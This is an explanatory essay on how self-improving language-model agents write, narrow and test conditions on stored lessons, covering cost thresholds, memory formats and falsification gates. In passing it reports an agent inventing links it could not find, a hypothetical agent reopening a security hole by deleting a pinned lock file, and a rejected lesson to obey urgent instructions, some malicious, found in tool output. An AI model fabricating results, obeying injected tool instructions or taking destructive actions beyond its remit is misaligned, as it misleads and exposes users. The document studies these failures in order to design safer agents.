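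A recorded exception is, by itself, an undercutting defeater. The exception "Don't follow this lesson if someone has pinned a package for security" removes the lesson's support for deleting the lock file but gives no reason to keep the file. The fact behind the exception may also be a rebutting defeater. If deleting the file would reopen a security hole, that is a reason to keep it.

This matters when an agent has more than one lesson that recommends deleting the lock file. As with ripple-down rules, an exception attached to one lesson doesn't affect the others. But if the agent also records that deletion could reopen a security hole, it has a reason against following any of them. Agents should therefore record why an exception exists.

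The reasons on each side can also be equally strong. If one reliable friend says it is raining and another says it is sunny, Pollock thinks we should believe neither. Deciding what to do is a separate question. Someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites can pick either, but a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may do better to wait if treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse.

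### How costs set the right breadth

Suppose that following a lesson gains b when it applies and loses h when it doesn't, and that ignoring it gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that it applies, the expected gain from following it is

p × b − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when p is greater than h/(b + h). With b = 10 and h = 40, the threshold is 40/50 = 0.8. At a probability of 0.9 the agent gains 5 on average by following the lesson, and at 0.7 it loses 5.

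Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived the same formula for deciding when to treat a patient. In their version, p is the probability that a patient has a disease, b is the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and h is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

The right breadth for a lesson therefore depends on the consequences of mistakes as well as on the evidence. Suppose the lock-file lesson applies in 95% of ordinary projects and 70% of projects that handle payments. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent should treat payment projects as an exception. If it worked on a copy it could easily restore, the loss from a mistake might be only 5, which would lower the threshold to 5/15, or about 0.33. The agent could then follow the lesson in both kinds of project.

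McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace open-ended rules, because people plan for the normal case before they think of exceptions such as sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are. But the threshold requires only the overall probability that the lesson applies, and a track record gives a rough estimate that includes exceptions nobody has named. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another success after n successes and no failures at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.67 after one success, which is too low for the lock-file lesson, and 0.83 after four, which is high enough. The estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that the agent would have noticed any failures.

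In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer also found that a test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Suppose the agent can find out for certain whether its lesson applies by reading the project's history, and that doing so counts as a loss of 1. Checking is better than ignoring the lesson if 10p − 1 is positive, which means p is above 0.1. It is better than following the lesson blindly if the expected loss it prevents, 40 × (1 − p), is greater than 1, which means p is below 0.975. Because this range is so wide, the agent should check in nearly every project.

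Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that the usual formula doesn't suit treatments that aim to prevent an event, such as a second blood clot. For these, they recommend treatment if the patient's risk of the event without it exceeds the treatment's risk of harm divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. The threshold rises to 5% for a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, so two patients with identical risks can be right to make different choices.

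### Who may narrow a lesson

Courts, guideline panels and learning programs all narrow their lessons when they find new exceptions, but they differ in who may narrow a lesson and what justification they require.

| | Who may narrow it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Any later court with a suitable case, including one that can't overrule the precedent | A new fact that justifies a different result, and a ruling that would leave the earlier result unchanged |
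| Guideline panel | The panel responsible for the recommendation | Evidence, or a strong argument, that the balance of benefit and harm is different for some patients |
| Learning program | Often the program itself | Often only that it judges an exception to be necessary |

According to Lamond's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, lawyers regard the law as already subject to distinctions that the earlier court didn't mention. In effect, they read every ruling as having unstated exceptions.

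A doctor can decide against a treatment for one patient without showing that the recommendation should change for anyone else, but a panel has to consider whole groups of patients. Panels must judge whether indirectness is serious enough to matter, and their cut-offs aren't always easy to justify. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that many guidelines class a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3% risk as low, but that it is unclear how these figures were calculated.

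Older learning programs had to meet a definite standard before they added an exception. PROTOS needed an expert's correction, and CHEF needed a causal explanation of the failure. A language-model agent can often just edit its notes. The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* can qualify its earlier guidance when new observations show its limits, and it decides for itself which changes the evidence supports.

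It is reasonable to narrow a lesson on little evidence when misapplying it does serious harm. With b = 10 and h = 40, an agent with an unnecessary exception loses 10 each time it misses a chance to use the lesson, while an agent with a missing exception loses 40 each time the lesson does harm. Widening a lesson should require better evidence. Courts can widen a rule by dropping a restriction, but Hart says they do so on the ground that no statute or earlier precedent requires the restriction. An agent that shortens its notes can drop a restriction without giving a reason or noticing that it has widened the lesson.

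## How agents write conditions onto stored lessons

An agent that edits its own notes can add or drop a condition at any time. The condition's effect on what the agent does depends on the format of the notes. The format may have no place for conditions, and even if it does, the agent may follow the advice without any check of the conditions first.

### Lessons-learned databases

Space agencies and armed forces faced this problem decades ago. NASA's Lessons Learned Information System has fields for an abstract, the event that prompted the lesson, the lesson and a recommendation. A format used in the US armed forces had fields for an observation, a discussion, the lesson and a recommended action. Both keep the source episode, which the coding agent left out of its lock-file lesson. But neither has a field for the conditions in which the recommendation applies, so a contributor who knows them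 has to put them in the narrative.

*Intelligent Lessons Learned Systems* (Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez, 2001) reviewed such databases and found that they did too little to get lessons reused. Like Aha's group, it reported that the databases were separate from users' work. It also criticised organisations for writing lessons as free text. Software can search free text for keywords, but in 2001 it could not easily work out which task a lesson was for or whether its conditions held, so it could not bring the lesson up at the right moment. Aha's group built its planning tool in response.

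Software can paste stored lessons straight into an AI agent's prompt, so getting them read is less of a problem. A language model also interprets free text far better than a keyword search does. Many agents therefore store lessons as free text again, which leaves the conditions up to whoever writes each entry.

### Six formats for an agent's lesson

Reflexion (2023) had little need to record when a lesson applies. According to *SkillEvoReg* (2026), its agent turns feedback on a task into a written reflection and reuses it in later attempts. When those attempts are at the same task, the reflection applies without a stated condition.

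AutoGuide (2024), built for new tasks, uses a language model to compare a successful attempt with a failed one. The model finds where they diverge, describes the situation at that point, and writes a guideline for it. Comparing the two attempts gives better evidence for a condition than a single success, because the failed attempt shows what happens when the agent does something else.

In ReasoningBank (2025), a model writes each lesson from one successful or failed attempt at a task, or from several attempts at the same task. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice, so any condition has to go into one of those three fields.

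*ConMem* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "strategy cards" that a model writes from the records of past tasks. Each card has slots for the state in which the strategy applies, the plan, how to carry it out and how to evaluate the result, plus trigger words.

A skill file contains a name, a description and full instructions. The agent sees only the name and description until it opens the file, so the description has to indicate when to open it. A person or an agent can write a skill file from whatever evidence they have. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes using the same kind of file for memory in general.

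Some coding tools let people attach a rule to certain file paths and show the agent that rule when it works on a matching file. People often write these rules from their own knowledge of a project, but agents can draft them too. Agent Skills Finder's *alirezarezvani self improving agent*, a page about one add-on, advises users to make the agent show its evidence before it turns a repeated fix into a rule.

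The lock-file lesson might look like this in each format. The entries are invented.

| Format | Sample entry | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | "Old lock-file entries clashed with the upgrade. Next time, delete the file and reinstall." | Nothing, if the agent is retrying the same task |
| AutoGuide | Context: tests fail after an upgrade, and old lock-file entries clash with it. Guideline: delete the file and reinstall. | A model, which matches the present context to the stored one |
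| ReasoningBank | Title: Rebuild stale lock files. Description: Fixes test failures after upgrades. Content: Delete the file and reinstall. | A program finds similar past tasks, and the model judges their lessons |
| ConMem | State: old entries clash with the upgrade. Plan: rebuild the lock file. Execution: delete it and reinstall. Evaluation: tests pass. Trigger: upgrade, failing tests. | A program scores the cards, and the model reads the chosen ones |
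| Skill file | Description: Repairs npm lock files. Use when tests fail after an upgrade. | The model, from the description and then the instructions |
| Path-limited rule | Path: package-lock.json. Rule: Do not regenerate this file, because it holds one library at a safe release. | A program checks the path, and the model applies the rule |

A program can check a file path without misreading it, but the path only triggers the rule. Opening package-lock.json doesn't show whether the file is safe to delete. The sample rule works because the second project's maintainers know about the pin and added the rule to that project. It protects the project from every agent that reads it, including those that have never deleted a lock file. But the coding agent's own lesson is unchanged, and could do harm in the next project that has a pin and no rule.

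The description in a skill file is usually a trigger too. An author can put the check for security pins in the skill's instructions, which the agent reads before it acts, and this also saves space in the prompt. harryfloyd suggests in *Remembers Everything, Learns Nothing* that a line belongs in an agent's always-loaded instructions only if the agent would make mistakes on most tasks without it. By that standard, the warning about pins would not belong there.

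### Who checks the applicability slot?

ConMem's cards have a slot for applicability, but the software mostly doesn't test its contents. A card's retrieval score is a weighted sum of five things: its similarity to the task, its matching trigger words, whether the slots the task seems to need are filled, the reliability of its source, and its general quality. The third doesn't depend on what is written in the slots, so a wrong condition adds as much to it as a right one.

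ConMem also scores each new card for internal consistency by counting its filled slots and the words that related slots share. A card with all four slots filled gets at least 0.65 out of 1, whatever the slots contain. Tan and colleagues do use preconditions in one place, the links between cards. ConMem follows a link marked "constrains" only if the current task activates its preconditions.

Some cards come from failures and carry warnings. Tan and colleagues propose, as a design principle, a threshold that matches Pauker and Kassirer's except that it adds a penalty c for the space a warning takes up. In the earlier notation, a warning is worth including if the strategy's chance of doing harm exceeds (b + c)/(b + h). With the earlier figures for the lock-file lesson and a c of 1, the threshold is 11/50, or 0.22.

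Agents with ConMem scored 10.9 to 12.9 points higher on average than agents with no memory, depending on the software that coordinated them. ConMem scored less than a point higher than ReMe, the best rival that needed no training. Tan and colleagues tried removing the links, the lessons from failure, and the step that resolves conflicts between cards, but not the applicability slot, so its contribution is unknown.

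If no program tests a lesson's condition, the model has to judge whether it holds. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) describes a medical agent for which a program selects skills at the start of each task. The agent then judges at every step whether the skills' conditions hold. A model can also mistake a stored condition for a fact about the present. For example, a negotiating agent with the lesson "if the other side is worried about cost, offer instalments" may start to assume that the other side is worried about cost. The prompt in *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) includes a warning that the conditions on the agent's strategy cards "are not facts about this conversation" and an instruction not to manufacture a situation to fit a card.

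An agent can also correct a condition after using it. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. An agent had a skill for examining an object under a lamp. At first, the skill applied when the agent could see the lamp or had picked up the object. After more episodes, the agent changed "or" to "and" because the skill requires both.

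### Keeping lessons from success and failure apart

Agents can learn from failures as well as successes, and the two may teach different things. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests this with a system called DualPM, which keeps a separate list for each. In the main experiment, it worked through tasks in blocks of 20:

1. The agent does all 20 tasks with the same two lists in its prompt.
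2. A language model reviews each task without seeing the correct answer. It drafts up to two lessons from what worked and up to two from what didn't. A failed task can still yield a success lesson, because some of its steps may have gone well.
3. The model merges the new drafts into the two lists in separate calls. Each list can hold ten lessons.

Every lesson in DualPM has a title, advice, supporting evidence, a confidence level and a field called "applicability". In practice this field holds a trigger, written as a phase of work followed by something the agent can observe. One lesson's entry is "error recovery: user provides authentication for authorized action." The condition is in the advice, which is to try the user's credentials first and ask for others only if the tool rejects them. DualPM doesn't search its memory, so for every task the agent reads all the lessons and has to judge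 which ones apply.

The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on 720 tasks in each of four settings. The agent had to search a large collection for the right tools and call them with the right inputs.

| Memory | Right tools found | Calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
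| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Failure lessons gave the agent a checklist of what was still missing, so it kept searching. Success lessons helped it organise the work and waste fewer calls. In one task, a user preparing a class wanted a fact about the number 42, some links on diversity, and an example of how people use the word "excellent". Without memory, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary tool, and invented the links. With both kinds of lesson, it searched for each item separately and found tools for all three.

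The differences in final answers between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance. Using both lists more than doubled the total token cost, including that of writing the lessons.

Keeping the lists apart makes exceptions harder to record. The call that updates the success list receives only success lessons and success drafts. If the coding agent learned from a failure that it should preserve security pins, DualPM would put this in the failure list and leave "delete the lock file and reinstall" unchanged in the success list. Both lessons would be in the model's prompt, but the model would have to infer that the failure lesson limits the success lesson.

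A lesson can include its own exceptions and still be easy to misapply. DualPM learned from file-handling tasks that the agent should trust a tool's explicit confirmation of success, and check further only if the response is ambiguous or something suggests a failure. This is sensible for confirming that a file has moved. But a model could easily apply it to passing tests too, and the coding agent's tests passed in the second project.

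### Confining a lesson to its task family

A system can also limit a lesson's scope without writing any conditions. *Scope Before You Persist* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a lesson available only for tasks of the same kind as those that produced it.

The agent repairs programs with nine families of mistakes, including boundary, ordering and tie-breaking mistakes. After each round, the model proposes a new version of a 360-character skill. A gate accepts the edit only if it improves results on the current family's test tasks and doesn't noticeably worsen results on earlier families.

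In all eight runs of the main experiment, the gate accepted the first edit, a rule for boundary errors. No other task family had appeared yet, so the rule could be tested only on boundary tasks. It raised their score by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the agent applied it to every family, the score fell by 0.461 for the "missing" family, 0.234 for rotation, 0.148 for tie-breaking and 0.117 for chunking.

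Cheng and colleagues then kept the same edits and the same program outputs, and changed only which tasks got the rule.

| Use of the accepted rule | Average score | Edits that lowered the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.775 | – |
| On every task | 0.713 | 6 of 8 |
| On boundary tasks only | 0.816 | 0 of 8 |

The rule was sound, and all the harm came from using it outside its scope. Averaged over the nine families, the gain on boundary tasks added 0.044 and the harm elsewhere subtracted 0.112.

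A longer experiment with 27 runs varied the order of the families. Confined lessons again scored highest, at 0.848, compared with 0.785 for lessons used everywhere and 0.793 for no lessons. The agent also learned more from confined lessons. The gate accepted 63 confined edits and only 12 unconfined ones, since a confined edit can't damage other families. A looser gate raised the score on the final tasks from 0.862 to 0.953, though 11 of the 287 edits it accepted did immediate harm.

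These results depend on knowing each task's family, and Cheng and colleagues supplied the labels. When the agent had to use a learned classifier instead, its score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. On the final tasks, it scored 0.862 with the right family's skill, 0.764 with only the initial skill, and 0.686 when they deliberately gave it the wrong family's skill. On these figures, using a classifier to choose the skill is better than using only the initial skill if the classifier is right more than about 44% of the time.

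The benefit also depends on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger at these tasks, the agent scored 0.914 whether or not it confined its lessons, and 0.909 with no lessons. The gate accepted only one or two edits across all the runs, so the agent had little to confine.

A family label is also a coarse condition. Both of the coding agent's projects would fall under "failing tests after an upgrade", so limiting the lock-file lesson to that family would not have protected the second project.

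### How rewriting removes conditions

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* identifies three faults in how agents rewrite their notes. Agents drop the conditions on a lesson, group episodes that don't belong together, and overfit to a narrow run of tasks.

One experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it update its memory after each of the same puzzles, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. When each update covered all the puzzles at once, it continued to solve all 19, even after 50 rounds. The information was the same in both cases, so the drop came from rewriting the memory one puzzle at a time.

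Better models are not immune. In another test, the researchers gave coding agents full control of their own memory for 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

These scores reflect all three faults together, so they don't show how much harm the lost conditions did. But conditions would be vulnerable, because an agent that rewrites a summary without the original records can't restore a condition that an earlier rewrite dropped. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a particular condition, the chance that it would still be there after 20 rewrites would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

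DualPM runs this risk because it deletes each block's drafts after merging them and keeps at most three pieces of evidence per lesson. The model may paraphrase that evidence.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes a text memory that merges similar skills. When a new skill closely resembles a stored one, the new procedure replaces the stored procedure, but the new bullet points are added to the existing list. Merging could therefore delete a condition written in the procedure but would keep one written in a bullet point.

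One remedy is to forbid paraphrase, as in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), where the prompt tells the model to copy a verified hint word for word onto a memory card. The card also records the goal, the visible objects and what the agent was carrying at the time. Another remedy is to keep the original episodes. Agents in the consolidation study that could choose to keep, delete or summarise episodes mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. But the researchers don't think this can work forever, because the records keep growing.

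An agent with limited space also has to guess which details will matter. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent, "We can move it to Friday." If the speaker can approve the change, the agent should save the date. If the speaker can only advise, it should save a link to whoever can approve it. A summary that left out the speaker's role would make advice look like approval.

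### The case for context-free lessons

Some researchers want agents to remove the context from lessons. In their survey of agent memory, Luo and colleagues describe the highest stage as "universal rules or skills" that are "detached from any specific scenario". They argue that lessons tied to their original tasks are fragmented, inefficient to search and hard to apply to anything new. A general rule is shorter, and an agent can use it in situations unlike any in its memory.

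*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, a system built on this idea. The system keeps a store of "task-agnostic" strategies, which its developers first filled from 407 data-science competitions.

Much of what an agent drops when it generalises is irrelevant. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, a model wrote skills after ordering all the weightlifting benches in an online shopping cart. When it wrote one skill for the whole task, the product keyword stayed in the code as a default, but when it wrote a separate skill for each part, such as logging in or filtering the cart, the skills worked for any product. The method did not depend on the product being a weightlifting bench, so removing the keyword lost no condition.

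However, a rule can be detached from its scenario and still include when to use it. The survey lists *MemSkill* (2026) as an example of the highest stage, yet each of its skills includes a description of when it applies. These skills need conditions even though they are general instructions for managing memory.

The survey doesn't compare the stages' performance, because the original studies used different models, prompts and tasks. A few experiments provide more direct evidence.

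DualPM gave an agent lessons from another user's tasks, which came from largely different domains, and did not let it change them. The agent answered 75% of tasks correctly, compared with 72% with no memory and 78% with lessons from its own tasks. When it could revise the borrowed lessons as it worked, it reached 78.5%. The borrowed lessons made the agent more efficient only after it revised them. General lessons therefore transfer, but lessons that an agent has fitted to its own work help more.

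The lamp-skill study compared skills with raw episodes on 100 household tasks. The agent succeeded on 75% of tasks with skills and 72% with episodes, a gap too small to show that skills are better. However, skills used about 62% fewer tokens of memory text. With randomly chosen records, the agent succeeded on only 58% of tasks, so an agent still has to select the right skills.

By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' boundary rule did serious harm when the agent applied it everywhere. *SkillGLoW* (2026) reports that when each long task needs a different solution, a single document of skills "collapses into generic discipline". Advice such as "check your work" transfers to every task because it contains so little detail.

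How much context to record depends on the lesson. DualPM's lesson about searching separately for each part of a request can be nearly context-free, because using it unnecessarily adds only a search or two. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. After an agent's output fails a format check, the system may save the advice "field formats should be rechecked" without recording when it applies. An agent that follows this advice too often wastes only a little time.

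An agent that deletes a lock file too often can reopen a security hole. Developers could let agents generalise freely about how to plan and search, but require them to record when a lesson applies, and the episode behind those conditions, if the lesson is to delete, overwrite or publish something.

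## Testing a lesson's conditions before it is kept or used

The conditions recorded with a lesson are guesses until somebody tests them on tasks other than the one that produced the lesson. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user of GitLab, a code-hosting site, had contributed. The expected answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it wrote that the agent should return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks that did have matching repositories, answered "N/A", and failed all 24 attempts. A trial on any one of those tasks would have exposed the problem.

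In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a method in which agents run such trials before they keep any lesson.

### How untested lessons behave

Tang and colleagues first studied what happens without a test. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson in ordinary prose. They measured how much the lesson changed the agent's average score on four groups of tasks:

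- **Source:** the original task and slight variations on it.
- **Near transfer:** tasks that need the same approach but differ in their details.
- **Boundary:** tasks that look similar but don't call for the lesson, such as a project with a security pin.
- **Previously solved:** tasks from the agent's archive of successes.

Many lessons raised scores on near-transfer tasks but lowered them on boundary tasks. Tang and colleagues also rated how specific each lesson was, giving higher ratings to lessons with explicit conditions and exceptions. Broad lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones on boundary tasks and on tasks the agent had previously solved. Errors accumulated as an agent stored successive lessons, even if it kept only lessons that improved its score on the source task.

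Specific lessons might do less harm simply because they are used less often. Tang and colleagues also took some lessons that both helped and did harm, and added a condition to each. This could reduce the harm while preserving the benefit, which is better evidence that missing conditions caused the harm. They wrote the conditions after looking at the failures and retested on the same tasks, so the repairs probably looked more effective than they would have on new tasks.

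### Turning a lesson into a hypothesis

FGSE writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. The middle column of this table is Tang and colleagues' example.

| Part | Flight booking | Lock-file lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates | Tests fail after an upgrade, and the lock file holds old entries that clash with it |
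| Behaviour change | Select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching | Delete the lock file and reinstall |
| Expected effect | The search is for a round trip and has both dates | The tests pass, and no package has moved to a release with a known security hole |
| Verifier | A program that checks the booking database | A script that runs the tests and scans for known security holes |

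Any exceptions have to go into the precondition. The expected effect and the verifier are what make the lesson testable.

The agent adopts the lesson temporarily and tries it on three sets of test tasks, called probes. By default, it uses 8 target probes, which meet the precondition but differ from the source task, 16 regression probes, which the agent can already solve, and 16 falsification probes, which are chosen to make the lesson fail. The falsification probes include tasks near the edge of the precondition or just outside it, previously solved tasks that resemble the source task, and decoys that look like the source task but need different behaviour.

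FGSE takes some probes from the agent's archive, creates others by varying the source task, and has a language model write more. It discards any probe that the verifier can't score reliably.

Let Δ(x) be the change in the verifier's score on probe x, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent has the lesson. The agent keeps the lesson only if it meets all three of these limits:

- **Target gain**, the average of Δ(x) over the target probes, is at least 0.03.
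- **Falsification failure rate**, the share of falsification probes on which the score falls or the expected effect doesn't occur, is at most 0.05.
- **Regression damage**, the average fall in score over the regression probes with any gains counted as zero, is at most 0.01.

If each probe is a pass-or-fail task that the agent runs once, one extra success among the 8 target probes is a gain of 0.125, which is enough. A single failure among 16 probes is a rate of 0.0625, which exceeds the limit, so the lesson must not fail on any of the other 32.

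The expected effect has to make sense on tasks where the lesson should stay inactive. Taken literally, the failure rule would count every correct one-way booking as a failure because it isn't a round trip. Presumably Tang and colleagues check for the expected effect only when the lesson is active.

### One attempt to narrow the precondition

If a lesson has enough target gain but fails the other limits, FGSE looks for a narrower precondition that separates the failed probes from the safe ones. It scores each candidate by adding the share of safe probes it would exclude to the share of failed probes it would still include. If the lowest total is low enough, FGSE adopts that precondition, builds new probes and runs the whole test again. It rejects the lesson if this second attempt fails.

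In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson's target gain was 10.4%, but it failed 3 of 16 falsification probes, which are tests designed to show where a lesson breaks. It failed because it also triggered when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a new reminder time. A narrower precondition required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. This reduced the target gain to 7.6% but eliminated the failures, and the agent kept the lesson.

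Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target probes but failed 5 of 16 falsification probes, some of which contained malicious instructions. No narrower precondition separated those failures cleanly, so FGSE rejected the lesson.

### The gate applied to the lock-file lesson

Suppose the coding agent tests its lock-file lesson with this gate, and four of the falsification probes and one regression probe are projects with a security pin. All the numbers in this example are invented.

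| Statistic | Limit | Original lesson | With a condition about pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gain | At least 0.03 | From 3 to 7 of 8 solved: 0.50 | From 3 to 6 of 8 solved: 0.375 |
| Falsification failure rate | At most 0.05 | 4 of 16: 0.25 | 0 of 16: 0 |
| Regression damage | At most 0.01 | 1 of 16 lost: 0.0625 | 0 of 16 lost: 0 |
| Decision | | Narrow and retest | Keep |

The original lesson helps a great deal but reopens a security hole in all five pinned projects. Adding the condition "nobody is using the lock file to hold a package at a safe release" excludes those projects, and the narrower lesson passes when tested on new probes.

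If the verifier had run only the tests, all five pinned projects would have counted as successes, and the agent would have kept the original lesson. The agent would also have kept it if none of the probes had contained a pin.

### Results

Tang and colleagues compared FGSE with many other agents. The table shows its results, in percentages, beside those of ACE, which continually revises a "playbook" of advice. Both used the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

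| Measure | ACE | FGSE |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites), tasks solved | 26.4 | 39.8 |
| AppWorld (apps), goals completed | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| τ-Retail (customer service), tasks passed | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Falsification failure rate | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Regression damage | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Kept lessons that did harm | 7.9 | 3.6 |

About one in 28 of the kept lessons still did harm, meaning that it lowered performance on tasks held back from the test. FGSE's advantage in tasks solved is sometimes smaller than the table suggests. With GPT-4o, FGSE solved 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.7% for CER, a method that reuses past browsing experience.

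In one run, FGSE kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had enough target gain and that an agent checking only for improvement would have kept. These 101 lessons failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes.

Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of FGSE at a time.

| Version | AppWorld score | Falsification failures (%) | Regression damage (%) | Harmful lessons kept (%) |
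|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 78.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Free-form lessons | 72.9 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| No target probes | 74.9 | 11.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| No falsification probes | 75.8 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| No regression probes | 76.9 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| No narrowing | 75.4 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| A language model decides | 74.1 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| No monitoring after use | 77.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

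The four-part format had the largest effect on both task scores and the share of harmful lessons. Narrowing mainly makes the agent more capable, because it lets the agent repair lessons it would otherwise have to discard. With a limit of about eight probes, targeted probes exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones.

A breakdown by benchmark gives rates of harmful lessons from 1.9% to 13.1%, with an average of about 7%. This average is twice the headline figure, so the breakdown probably covers a different set of lessons. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current models may benefit less from FGSE. In the code-repair experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a stronger model gained almost nothing from stored lessons.

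The test also takes a lot of compute. Running 40 probes with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, and the agent can propose three lessons after each task. One task could therefore lead to 240 more runs, unless the agent reuses earlier results.

### Looking things up before storing a lesson

An agent can check some conditions by looking them up, without running trials. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a second agent, the curator, does this checking and writes the memories after each task. It has read-only access to the same databases or documents as the first agent, so it can check a proposed lesson's preconditions, try the lesson on other data, or find out whether an old entry is still true.

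On a set of database questions, the agent passed 39% with no memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with memory that the curator had checked. The 3-point gain from checking could easily be due to chance. Checked memory also reduced the number of queries per question from 5.6 to 4.7, but these counts exclude the curator's own work. If the curator has no safe way to read the environment, it relies on the incomplete record of the task.

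### Checking again at the moment of use

A lesson that passed every test can still come up in the wrong situation. FGSE therefore checks each stored precondition against the current state of the task. A small language model or a coded rule scores the match from 0 to 1, and FGSE activates the lesson if the score is at least 0.5. Because the state includes what has happened so far, a lesson can become applicable partway through a task. FGSE also stops retrieving a lesson if its expected effect too often fails to occur.

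By default, the threshold is the same for a lesson about filling in dates and a lesson about deleting files. Under Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the lock-file lesson needed a probability of 0.8. If the precondition score is a fair estimate of that probability, the default threshold of 0.5 is too low for that lesson.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) marks each condition as true, false or unknown instead of using a score, which also doesn't distinguish a doubtful condition from an unchecked one. An agent can retrieve a lesson whose conditions are unknown, but acting on it requires a stricter check. The agent asks for any missing fact that could change its next step, and it repeats the check before each action because a new observation can make a condition false.

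### Repairing remembered actions

A memory can also fail because the agent's interface has changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, using ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. They gave agents full records of past successes that used an older action format. For example, an old record might contain "put the mug in the cabinet" when the simulator now accepts only "move the mug to the cabinet".

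The old records lowered the scores of two Qwen models. The smaller model solved 72.4% of 134 tasks without them and 20.1% with them, while the larger fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. After Li and colleagues corrected the actions in 19 of 877 lines, the smaller model solved 82.1% and the larger 88.1%.

Their method, MATE, makes such repairs without calling a language model:

1. It removes old instructions from the record.
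2. It pairs each action with the observation before it (the assumed state) and the observation after it (the effect).
3. It looks up each action in a fixed table of old and new forms, and rewrites only exact matches.
4. It arranges the result to suit the type of task and cuts it to a token limit.

With MATE, the models solved 81.3% and 93.3% of the tasks, using about a tenth as much memory text as the full records. Only the larger model's gain over having no memory was statistically significant. Without the rewriting step, the smaller model solved 51.5%.

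MATE displays the old state an action assumes beside that action and leaves the model to check whether it matches the present one. Displaying the state had no clear benefit, since a bare list of the same repaired actions did about as well (79.1% and 91.8%). The old state is only what the agent observed before acting, so the result is weak evidence about well-chosen conditions. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will use a condition just because the condition is in its prompt.

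Repair didn't always help. When the records came from the current version of ALFWorld, full records did about as well as MATE. On a travel-planning benchmark, full records did better, probably because MATE dropped details that the planner needed.

*Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot memory system in which the agent compares a skill's precondition with the current scene before using the skill. For example, if the scene shows that the microwave door is already open, the agent doesn't choose a skill for opening it.

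### Code or a model as the judge

Code can check the simplest conditions quickly. In *ReSkill* (2026), the step number or a text pattern in the agent's last action determines when the agent sees a skill. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) puts a coded check at microseconds and a language model's check, which also uses tokens, at seconds. The difference adds up for an agent that checks several conditions before every action.

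But code can check only what someone has written a rule for. *trajectory-judge* (2026) applied eight coded rules to records of agents' work containing six types of fault. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms. No rule specified the required order of tools, and none examined the agent's written reply. Code can find a version clash in a lock file, but deciding whether a maintainer's note means "keep this version for security" usually requires a reader.

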